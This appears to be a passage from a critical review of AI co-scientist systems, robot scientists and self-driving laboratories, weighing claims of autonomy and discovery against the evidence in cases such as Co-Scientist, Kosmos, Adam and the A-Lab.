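In another test, Co-Scientist had to explain why identical cf-PICIs occur in very different species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already worked out the answer but not yet published it. These pieces of DNA travel in virus-like particles and can carry antibiotic-resistance genes between bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid, the shell that holds the DNA, but needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria.

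The researchers had shown experimentally that cf-PICI capsids can attach to tails from different phages. Since a tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, this lets cf-PICIs spread to new species. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a page of background and two earlier papers. Within two days, it ranked the same explanation first among five lines of research.

*New Scientist* reported in 2025 that much of this answer was already in print. Penadés's group published one of the two papers in 2023, and its title stated that these elements steal phage tails to spread. The missing step was that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had been published separately and the system had put them together.

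Connecting published findings is still useful, and many discoveries begin that way. But this result is much more modest than solving a problem in two days that took scientists about ten years. The scientists spent that time discovering the elements and running experiments, and Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the system built on decades of research. The question was also written by people who knew the answer, so its wording may have directed the system towards it.

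This case avoids one weakness of the drug tests, because the system itself ranked the correct hypothesis first and nobody had to pick it out. However, it is a single question, and the system was not compared with a phage biologist given the same page and papers. Testing the system on unpublished findings from many laboratories would give a better estimate of how often it succeeds.

### Robin's second round

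Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to propose the next experiment. Ghareeb and Chang (2025) applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness in which cells behind the retina's light detectors deteriorate. These cells engulf and digest worn-out material from the detectors, a process called phagocytosis.

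Robin's literature agents, which build on the PaperQA2 system, suggested treating the disease by increasing phagocytosis. They also proposed a laboratory test and a list of drugs. Scientists ran the test on cultured cells, and Robin's data-analysis agent identified the compound Y-27632 as effective. Robin then recommended measuring which genes the compound affected. After scientists did so, Robin analysed the data and proposed more candidates, including ripasudil, which also increased phagocytosis.

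People selected the disease, ran all the physical experiments, and wrote the specialised instructions that the data-analysis agent needed. Ghareeb and Chang accurately call the process "semi-autonomous". They also write that Robin discovered and validated the drug autonomously, but the validation depended on people in a laboratory.

Ripasudil is already a glaucoma medicine in Japan. Ghareeb and Chang say that nobody had proposed it for dry macular degeneration, so the new idea is to use a known eye drug for another eye disease. An effect on cultured cells makes it only a candidate treatment, although the abstract calls it a "novel treatment".

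Y-27632 and ripasudil both block the enzyme ROCK, so a pharmacologist who saw the first result might well have tried other ROCK inhibitors next, especially those already in medical use. A simple control experiment would be to give several specialists Robin's first set of results and ask what they would test next. Comparing their choices with Robin's would show how much its second round had added.

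### Kosmos and the accuracy of its claims

Kosmos carries out a longer stretch of research without help. Given a dataset and a goal, it runs data-analysis and literature agents in parallel for up to 12 hours. The agents share a structured record of their findings, which the system uses to plan further work. Its final report links each statement to code or a published source.

For *Kosmos* (2025), independent specialists checked 102 statements from three of these reports. They had to reproduce data-analysis claims with their own analysis, which could give different numbers but had to support the central idea. For literature claims, they looked for support in published research and marked a claim as refuted if any part was obviously wrong. They could also answer "unsure" for either type. The third category covered interpretations that combined several findings.

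The counts in this table follow from the reported percentages and the total of 102.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The first two types were about equally reliable, but interpretations were correct much less often. If all statements were equally likely to be correct, a gap this large between interpretations and the rest would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. The true gap could still be much smaller or larger, because the sample contains only 19 interpretations and statements from the same report may share an error.

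One system made all the statements, so differences between models or scaffolds can't explain the gap. A researcher with limited time should probably focus first on the conclusions that combine several results. That fits the experiment with AutoResearchClaw, where most of the gain from scripted advice on 25 topics came from better analysis of the results.

But interpretations are also harder for people. The audit had no human-written reports on the same datasets, so it can't show whether Kosmos interprets results worse than a scientist would. It also doesn't show how much a supervisor would improve the interpretations, because nobody guided the system during the runs.

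The project also reports seven discoveries. Three of them reproduced findings that scientists had already made but that Kosmos had not accessed during its runs, so existing results served as an independent check, as with the cf-PICI question. However, people chose the datasets and goals, and readers can't tell from seven highlighted successes how many runs produced nothing of interest.

### Proteins that bind

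The Virtual Lab, described in *Nature* in 2025, organises agents like a research group. A language model acting as principal investigator leads specialist agents in fields such as immunology and machine learning, while another agent criticises their work. Kyle Swanson, a PhD student in James Zou's group, led the study, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*.

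The task was to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, that would bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of inventing new ones. They devised a pipeline that combined a protein language model, a structure predictor and a program that estimates binding energy. According to Biohub, John Pak of the Biohub, who worked on the project, found the pipeline creative but reasonable.

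The human researcher wrote only 1.3 per cent of the words in the discussions. This figure is a poor measure of the researcher's share of the decisions, because a one-sentence agenda can determine what the agents discuss for the next hour. The researcher set the overall goal and the meeting agendas, so Gottweis and colleagues describe the Virtual Lab as working under high-level human supervision.

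Laboratory scientists made and tested 92 of the designs. More than 90 per cent could be produced in soluble form, which is necessary for a useful nanobody. Two bound better to a recent variant while still binding strongly to the original virus. The study did not include a comparable set of nanobodies designed by specialists using the same software, so it can't show whether the agents' pipeline was better than an ordinary one.

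Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a clearer success rate from a more recent project, in which two Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets. Anthropic gave the models no scientific guidance after the initial prompt, though staff approved requests such as network access and kept the computers running. Claude designed 30 proteins per target in each set of runs, and two outside companies made and tested them.

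Of 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27 per cent) bound to their targets. The designs succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets, but all 90 designs for the other, maltose-binding protein, failed. Because the results include the failures, they give a much better picture of the system's reliability than a few successes chosen by experts would.

Anthropic compares this success rate with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent, based on a public database. For one target, RBX1, it also compared Claude's designs with the entries in a design competition. Forty per cent of the designs from one Claude model bound to RBX1, compared with 3.7 per cent of the entries, and Claude's top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winner's.

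These results are impressive, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy. The entrants may have had less computing power, and the database figures cover other targets and methods. People also contributed a great deal in advance. The prompt was about 30,000 tokens long, roughly the length of a short book, and Claude used specialised design software that scientists had developed. Anthropic expects that experts who guided Claude during the work would get even better results, but it did not test this. Running the same campaign with and without an expert would test the effect of human guidance directly.

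### The disputed enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that seemed to need even less human direction. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Days later, a researcher in Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for years.

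*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that in 21 hours, about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20, for which they wrote detailed reports. One agent found evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a phage. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

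Conventional software searches for features researchers specify in advance, so it can miss an unexpected pattern. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report, based on session records, that Claude found the tandem repeats by reading the DNA sequence directly. They named the enzyme family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. During infection, the repeats produce a series of separate short RNAs.

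Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had already described the enzyme and the non-coding region beside it. The claimed discovery is that this region contains repeats and forms a system with the enzyme and a neighbouring gene. People did the laboratory experiments and made the final interpretation. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the preprint has not passed peer review.

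Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished research contains essentially the same finding. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. The group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found on its own.

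Mestre had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) likewise reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those conversations.

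In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work and does not claim that it did so deliberately. He says information about his research may have reached the model through training, or Anthropic's scientists may have provided more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He considers the second explanation more plausible.

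The two groups could also have reached the same result independently, since the enzyme and the experimental data were public. Session records can help show how an agent noticed the repeats, but not everything the model had learned in training. An outside review of the training data would be more informative about the first explanation. The full instructions, including those from any unsuccessful earlier searches, would help settle the second.

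Mestre's earlier work would weaken Anthropic's claim to be first, but it would not by itself show that people guided the agents. Even an unguided search could owe much to its designers. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that people at the top of their fields had guided the agents. On his lab's blog, he counted four senior molecular biologists among the preprint's six authors. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the agents had made a real advance by judging for themselves what was interesting in the data.

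Comparing the agents with specialists on the same database, or letting non-specialists direct the agents, would help separate these contributions. Testing the other 19 shortlisted candidates in the laboratory would show how often the agents' judgment leads to a real finding. Such comparisons may become harder if researchers stop sharing unpublished work with AI systems. Finkelstein expects many to hesitate to share it, and Mestre has already announced that he is moving to other models.

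## Robot scientists in biology

Unlike the co-scientist systems, robot scientists run their own laboratory tests. Ross King's group has built several, first at Aberystwyth in Wales and later at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The best known is Adam, which looked for the functions of genes in baker's yeast. King traces Adam back to a 2004 study, but *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) dates Adam's hardware to the end of 2005. The 2004 results came from a simpler predecessor.

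### Reasoning from growth to genes

*The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) describes how the first machine worked. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and biologists can obtain strains that each lack one of them. If the missing gene codes for an enzyme the cell needs, the strain may stop growing until someone supplies a chemical it can no longer make. The chemicals that restore growth are therefore clues to what the gene does.

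The machine stored what biologists knew about one part of yeast metabolism as a logic program, a network in which enzymes connect one chemical to the next. The program predicted that a strain would grow only if a path led from the supplied chemicals to three essential amino acids. The machine formed hypotheses by abduction, reasoning backward from a strain's failure to grow to a missing connection that would explain it. Conclusions reached this way are uncertain because several missing connections may explain the same failure.

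Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, describes a yeast strain without the gene YPR060C. The strain does not grow on the basic medium, even with added chorismate, but it grows with added prephenate. Yeast normally turns chorismate into prephenate, so the missing gene probably codes for the enzyme that does this.

### Choosing an experiment by its cost

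Several hypotheses usually fit the first results, and the chemicals that could separate them differ greatly in price. The machine estimates how much it would cost in total to find the right hypothesis if it started with a given experiment t:

cost(t) ≈ C(t) + M × [p(t) × J(growth) + (1 − p(t)) × J(no growth)]

C(t) is the price of the experiment, M is the average price of the remaining experiments, and p(t) is the probability that the strain grows. To calculate p(t), the machine adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that predict growth. J estimates how many more experiments it will need after each outcome:

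J = −Σ p(h) ⌊log₂ p(h)⌋

The sum covers the hypotheses consistent with that outcome, p(h) is the probability of each, and the brackets round down to a whole number. The machine runs the experiment with the lowest estimated total. An exact calculation would require considering every possible sequence of experiments, which quickly becomes impractical.

Suppose there are four equally likely hypotheses and later experiments cost 100 on average. One experiment costs 60 and separates two hypotheses from the other two, which leaves one more experiment to do, for an expected total of 160. Another costs 20 but tests a single hypothesis. A quarter of the time it identifies the correct hypothesis. Otherwise it leaves three, which the formula counts as two more experiments, so the expected total is 170. The machine would choose the first experiment unless its price rose above 70.

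### The 2004 comparison

King's group tested this method on eight genes whose functions they already knew. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists nine chemicals that the robot could add singly or in pairs, giving 360 possible experiments. The robot could run at most five per gene.

The Israeli science site Hayadan reports that the machine was 79.5 per cent accurate, compared with 73.9 per cent for always choosing the cheapest remaining experiment and 57.4 per cent for choosing at random. According to *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), the method cut costs threefold compared with choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredfold compared with random choice.

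Much of the hundredfold saving comes from avoiding one chemical, phosphoenolpyruvate. It costs 9,375 on Aberystwyth University's relative price scale, while the next most expensive chemical costs 633. Phosphoenolpyruvate appears in one in five of the possible experiments. If the price of a pair of chemicals is the sum of their individual prices, it accounts for almost 90 per cent of the average cost of a random experiment. Anyone who knew the prices would have avoided it, so the threefold saving is better evidence that the machine chose experiments well.

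The group also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. In a passage that Craven quotes, they report no significant difference between the robot and the best of the nine in the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. Matching the best of nine people is a demanding standard, but a trial this small could easily miss a real difference. Still, this is a rare direct comparison of people and a machine making the same research decision. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, note that researchers usually evaluate such methods on simulated or stored data because new laboratory experiments are impractical. The 2004 comparison of the three strategies, however, used real yeast.

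The machine still needed a technician for several steps, such as moving trays in and out of incubators, and about a quarter of its growth readings were wrong. For five of the eight genes, it could at best narrow the answer to a group of two or more enzymes, because the laboratory lacked the chemicals to tell them apart.

### Adam's 20 hypotheses

Adam had to discover which yeast genes code for the enzymes behind certain reactions. Biologists knew that the reactions took place but not which genes were responsible. Adam's model covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, too many for the purely logical search that the first machine used. Instead, according to the *Supporting Online Material* for its 2009 results, Adam looked in other organisms for genes that code for the same type of enzyme, then searched yeast for genes with similar sequences and treated each match as a hypothesis.

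Adam also chose experiments more simply. It looked for chemicals within two reactions of the missing enzyme and used those that the laboratory had in stock. For each one, it compared normal yeast with a strain that lacked the suspected gene, with and without the chemical. In simplified form, it was looking for a difference between two differences:

D = (growth of the deletion strain with the chemical − without it) − (growth of normal yeast with the chemical − without it)

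If the gene has nothing to do with the reaction, D should be close to zero. The expected effects were small, so Adam repeated each of the four combinations 24 times on a plate and varied their positions in case some parts of the plate favoured growth. Instruments measured how cloudy each culture became, and software turned the measurements into growth curves. A machine-learning method then determined whether the curves could be told apart. Adam could use the results to update its model before the next cycle. The whole investigation used more than 6.6 million measurements.

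Sparkes and colleagues report that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12, none of which had earlier evidence. Published research already supported another six, which Adam had treated as open because its database was incomplete. These six were a useful check on the method. Of the remaining two, one had only weak support from the growth data and the other was probably wrong.

Researchers then checked three of Adam's conclusions by hand. Each linked a gene to 2-aminoadipate transaminase, an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine and that biologists had studied since the 1950s. The researchers purified the proteins from the three genes and tested whether each could carry out the enzyme's reaction. They also built strains that lacked two of the genes at once. The results supported all three conclusions, although the *Supporting Online Material* calls one only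 probable. A public database had already linked another of the genes to this enzyme, so the manual experiments covered only two of the 12 new findings. The evidence for the other ten is mainly growth curves.

Adam was probably wrong to conclude that the gene BCY1 codes for an enzyme called glutaminase. All 11 chemicals that Adam tested had the predicted effect, but BCY1 was already known to help regulate other enzymes, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model did not include regulation, so Adam could not generate this explanation, and more growth experiments of the same kind would not have revealed it. People found the problem by reading the literature, though they haven't ruled out that the gene does both jobs.

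The Science Media Centre collected outside reactions, including one from an expert who thought Adam was "more like a junior lab assistant" than a scientist. That understates Adam's role, because it proposed its own hypotheses, although every hypothesis was that a particular gene codes for a particular enzyme.

### Eve and Genesis

Adam's successor Eve worked on early-stage drug discovery. King and colleagues had suggested using robot scientists for this in 2005, with a model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure. Mass screening tests every compound in a collection, whereas a machine with such a model can test some of them, use the results to predict which structures are promising, and choose the next compounds accordingly. This saves money if tests are expensive, but the machine may miss an effective compound with an unusual structure.

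Eve therefore relied less than Adam on competing explanations and was closer to a self-driving laboratory, which optimises a stated property. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* reports that Eve found new drug candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, a parasite that causes malaria. It predicts that researchers will keep forming the broader hypotheses while automated systems design and run the experiments.

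*Genesis* (2024) describes the next robot scientist in the series, designed for systems biology, the study of how the many parts of a cell work together. The group's 2026 system also uses the vocabulary developed for Genesis to help organise its data.

### Language models join the loop

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, 2026) describes a system that combines automated reasoning, language models and laboratory robots. The system starts with about 60,000 recorded relations, for example, that yeast without a certain gene is less resistant to a certain chemical. A logic program searches these records for patterns, and a statistical model then links the patterns to amino acid levels that another laboratory had measured in thousands of yeast strains.

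For example, yeast strains with low resistance to lithium tended to contain little arginine, an amino acid, so the system inferred that extra arginine might help yeast survive lithium. It produced 1,933 such hypotheses.

The system used the language model, GPT-4o, only after forming these hypotheses. One agent wrote several experimental plans, another chose the best, and a third turned it into instructions that software could check. Robots then grew the yeast for 20 hours and measured its growth, and a mass spectrometer measured the chemicals inside the cells. Each experiment also included a second amino acid, expected to have no effect, to show whether any change was specific to the first.

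The system tested seven hypotheses from the original list and one follow-up. It checked a ninth against data it had already collected.

| Supplement and stress | Effect on resistance | Specific to the supplement? | Did the supplement build up in the cells? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | As predicted | Yes | Yes |
| Glutamate, spermine | As predicted | Yes | Not clearly |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Opposite | No | Not clearly |
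| Glutamine, acetic acid | Opposite | No | Not clearly |
| Lysine, high sugar | Opposite | Yes | Yes |
| Arginine, lithium | No clear effect | No | Yes |
| Proline, lactic acid | No clear effect | No | Yes |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid (follow-up) | As predicted | Yes | No, the level fell |
| Proline, formic acid (stored data) | No clear effect | No | Not clearly |

Three of the nine hypotheses correctly predicted a specific effect on resistance. Of these, only the hypothesis about arginine and caffeine was also right about the assumed cause, a build-up of the supplement inside the cells. Among the seven hypotheses from the original list, two predicted the effect correctly, three got the direction wrong and two showed no clear effect. Two correct directions out of five is about what chance would produce. The sample is too small to show that the predictions are useless, but it provides no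 evidence that most of the other 1,926 would hold.

The experiments were still informative. Lysine strongly protected yeast against high sugar, although the system had predicted the opposite. Brunnsåker and colleagues found little earlier work that directly linked lysine and high sugar.

The follow-up completed one cycle from experimental result to new experiment. After the prediction about glutamate and formic acid failed, a statistical model ranked the chemicals in the cells by how well they predicted growth. The next experiment used aminoadipate, the highest-ranked chemical available in the laboratory. It partly protected the yeast against formic acid, but the combined effect is hard to interpret because both substances are highly toxic to yeast on their own.

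The system also used stored results to avoid running another experiment. Proline had been the comparison in the aminoadipate test, so the system already had data showing that proline did not lower resistance to formic acid.

People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates, and transferred files between unconnected computers. They also reviewed every experimental plan for safety before the robots ran it. Brunnsåker and colleagues think that better equipment and additional agents could eventually take over these tasks. They write that people need to provide no intellectual input beyond defining the system's scope and limitations.

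### Decisions made before and after the loop

Defining the scope is a large part of the work, however, and in all three yeast studies people chose the organism, the kind of question and the form an answer could take. For the 2026 system, they also selected the databases and kept only traits their equipment could measure. When the researchers tried hypotheses that combined several conditions, the language models sometimes confused the direction of an effect. King told Euronews, in remarks carried by Antena 3, that people would remain essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider context and developing research programmes.

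The background model matters most when it is wrong. Adam could reject a hypothesis within its model, but it could not discover that the model left out regulation. The 2026 system assumes that the amount of an amino acid in a cell is what changes resistance. It measured those amounts as well as growth, so its data could count against that assumption, as they did for aminoadipate. Brunnsåker and colleagues then suggested that substances the cell makes from the supplements might be responsible instead, and that models of how chemicals flow through the cell might work better.

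People also explained why the successful result might matter. Caffeine inhibits TORC1, a group of proteins that responds to nutrients, and arginine affects the same group. Brunnsåker and colleagues propose TORC1 as the probable link between the two, but their experiment did not test this. The language models had suggested mechanisms for the hypotheses, but the team made little use of them, so it remains unclear whether the system could have found a good explanation without help.

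## Self-driving laboratories

Self-driving laboratories usually look for the recipe that gives the best result, whereas robot scientists such as Adam test explanations. Researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University recently used one such laboratory, PoLARIS, to make lead-free nanocrystals brighter. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* reports that PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours. The scientists chose the starting materials and the property to improve, and the algorithm varied the proportions, temperature and reaction time.

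### How the algorithm picks an experiment

Many of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the result of every recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so its predictions are most certain for recipes close to those already tested. A rule then scores the untested recipes, and the laboratory tries the one with the highest score.

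One common score is the expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, counting anything worse as zero. If the prediction is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the best result so far is f*, the formula is

EI = (μ − f*) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − f*) / σ.

Φ(z) is the probability that the recipe beats the best result, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The score rises with both the predicted result and the uncertainty, because an uncertain recipe may turn out much better than expected.

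Suppose the best yield so far is 70 per cent, and the algorithm has to choose between three recipes.

| Recipe | First prediction | Expected improvement | Prediction after testing B | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 ± 2 | 2.17 | 72 ± 2 | 2.17 |
| B | 66 ± 10 | 2.30 | 60 (measured) | 0 |
| C | 65 ± 10 | 1.98 | 60.2 ± 6 | 0.13 |

Recipe A has an 84 per cent chance of beating the record and B only 34 per cent, but the algorithm tries B first because B could beat the record by much more. B yields only 60 per cent, six points below the prediction. C is similar to B, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two predictions, so the model lowers its prediction for C by 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points and becomes more certain about it. A is very different from both, so the prediction for A stays the same, and the algorithm tries A next.

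How an algorithm should choose the next experiment depends on the goal. EcoBOT, a system at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, studies how copper affects the growth of a grass. Its algorithm picks the copper concentrations where the model is least certain, because the aim is to predict growth rather than maximise it. According to EIN Presswire's *Meet EcoBOT*, this improved the accuracy of the predictions by more than 30 per cent.

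### The mobile robotic chemist

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) describes an early example of a long autonomous search. A robot at the University of Liverpool moved around an ordinary laboratory and operated its instruments, looking for better catalysts that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It carried out 688 experiments in eight days, guided by a form of Bayesian optimisation that plans experiments in batches. The best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it started with.

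People had chosen the reaction, the measurement and the ten variables the robot could change. The algorithm was given no chemical knowledge and treated all the ingredients as equally promising at the start. It could identify an ingredient that helped, but it could not explain why it helped or suggest one that wasn't on the list. The sixfold gain is relative to the starting mixtures, so it doesn't show what a chemist could have achieved with the same robot and number of experiments.

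Volk and Abolhasani propose four levels of autonomy for such laboratories in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs in chemistry and materials science* (2024):

- **Piecewise:** an algorithm suggests experiments, and people pass its instructions and the results back and forth.
- **Semi-closed-loop:** the algorithm and equipment communicate directly, but people still do some steps, such as taking a measurement or resetting the equipment.
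- **Closed-loop:** the laboratory runs, measures and selects experiments without human help.
- **Self-motivated:** the system also sets its own scientific goals.

No laboratory had been found at the last level. The mobile robotic chemist was a closed-loop system during its eight-day run. The levels describe whether people or machines do the work, so a closed-loop laboratory may still misinterpret its results.

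### How the A-Lab makes and identifies materials

The best-known dispute about a self-driving laboratory concerns the A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. According to Chemistry World (2024), they claimed that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71 per cent.

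The researchers have since corrected *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, and the numbers below come from the current version. They began with the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures, and looked for compounds that should be stable but did not appear in the main database of known crystals. They ruled out toxic, radioactive and very rare elements, as well as compounds that would react with air. From the remaining 146 candidates, they chose 57 whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

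For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures looks for similar known materials and proposes up to five sets of ingredients based on them. Another model suggests a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours and grind the product. People fill the ingredient bottles, clean the sample holders and deal with equipment faults.

If none of these recipes produces a powder that is more than half target material, an active-learning algorithm looks for a better one. It records which substances react with each other and avoids routes that get stuck at a very stable intermediate product. For example, the first route to CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate, formed two phosphates that left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom to drive the final reaction. The algorithm found a route that left 77, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent.

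The A-Lab identifies its powdered products by X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, which gives each crystal a pattern of peaks. A neural network estimates from the measured pattern which crystals are in the powder. Software then adjusts a calculated pattern for that mixture until it fits the measured one as closely as possible, a step called Rietveld refinement. A good fit does not prove that the estimated mixture is right, because a different mixture may fit just as well.

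### Were the materials new?

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They examined 43 compounds, including two that the A-Lab's researchers had finished by hand. Seven were partial successes, with the target making up less than half of the product. They counted the problems in the other 36, some of which had more than one.

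| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| There is no evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Other researchers had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common problem is how the database handles disorder. It assigns each kind of atom its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials similar atoms often share positions at random. Standard calculations can't easily represent a position that is, say, three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel. A known disordered material can therefore appear in the database as an unknown ordered one.

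Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds finished by hand, shows how to tell the difference. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are known to mix in any proportion. If the metal atoms are mixed at random, the width of the crystal's repeating unit should be a weighted average of the widths for the two oxides:

0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 ≈ 4.203 ångströms

The A-Lab researchers' own structure file gave 4.203. The measured pattern also lacked a peak that the ordered crystal would produce. The powder was therefore almost certainly a known mixture of the two oxides.

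Other cases are harder to decide. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions of one lead compound have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues preferred the disordered version, which is related to the ancient pigment Naples yellow, because it was already known and explained the data. They argue that researchers who claim a new material must show that known ones can't account for the measurements.

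By the critics' count, the A-Lab had made only three of its 58 targets as predicted, and other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. The critics found the evidence convincing for only one, CaFe₂P₂O₉. The active-learning algorithm had improved the recipe for this compound, so even the critics' count includes a success for the A-Lab's planning.

The critique also has limits. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not claim that their alternative fits are definitive or that the predicted ordered materials are impossible to make.

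### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World reports that he agreed a person could do a better refinement but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They replaced "novel" in the title with "inorganic" and removed one compound that had mistakenly been in the training data. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the remaining 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. The official result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent.

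The counts of 36 and three successes differ mainly because the two groups define success differently. The corrected article counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered. Leeman and colleagues reject this because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The reanalysis did address their objection that nobody had properly considered known materials. Szymanski and colleagues report that, for each of the 36 successes, they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. Independent reviewers assessed this work, but the A-Lab's own researchers carried it out.

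The stages of the project differed greatly in how well they worked.

| Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Choosing targets | The calculations ignored disorder, and the search missed earlier reports |
| Planning recipes from the literature | Made 30 of the 36 confirmed targets |
| Improving failed recipes | Raised the yield for nine targets, six of which had started at zero |
| Handling samples | Robots tested 353 recipes in 17 days |
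| Identifying products | The researchers confirmed 36 of 40 successes; critics found many very poor fits |
| Judging novelty | The researchers withdrew the original claim |

The planning successes depend on how the products were identified, so fewer would count under the critics' stricter definition. The robots' output does not depend on that identification, and Leeman and colleagues also praised the automation.

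People were at least partly responsible for the failure to judge novelty. They decided what counted as new, chose the title and wrote the claims, which *Nature*'s reviewers accepted. Specialists in solid-state chemistry found the errors when they examined the data. Human involvement helped only when people had the relevant expertise and examined the relevant evidence.

Practical skill made a smaller difference, raising the A-Lab's success rate from 63 to 67 per cent. Slow reactions had prevented the lab from making 11 of its targets. Researchers made two more targets by regrinding the failed samples and heating them to higher temperatures. The A-Lab's algorithm couldn't choose these routine steps, but engineers could add them.

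The experts who check the patterns are harder to replace. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that a knowledgeable person would have to analyse the data until AI systems learned to handle disorder. Leeman and colleagues point out that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if it has to wait for that person.

The problem also arose with Microsoft's generative model MatterGen. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt found that a supposedly new compound Microsoft had used to demonstrate the model was a known disordered material already in the model's training data.

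### Language models as planners

Bayesian optimisation needs a list of variables and a number to improve, whereas a language model can start from a written request. Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated this in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023). Their system, Coscientist (unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist), used GPT-4 to search the web, read equipment manuals, and write code for laboratory robots.

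Coscientist planned and ran two reactions that join carbon atoms. When its code for a heating device failed, it consulted the manual and corrected the command. People moved the sample plates between instruments but made no decisions during the run. Since chemists already knew both reactions, the test showed that the system could turn a request into a working procedure, but not that it could discover new chemistry.

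AutoLabs, a more recent system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also translates a scientist's goals into robot instructions. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that AutoLabs' developers tested 20 versions on five experiments, running each version ten times. The final version produced instructions the equipment could load for four of the experiments and had occasional problems with the fifth. The robot physically carried out only two of the experiments.

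AutoLabs checks its own instructions before a person reviews them. Checks against a list of specific criteria improved the procedure. Open-ended checks were better at finding wrong amounts of chemicals, but they sometimes introduced unnecessary steps, such as adding extra water. Access to earlier validated procedures helped one version of the system and made another worse.

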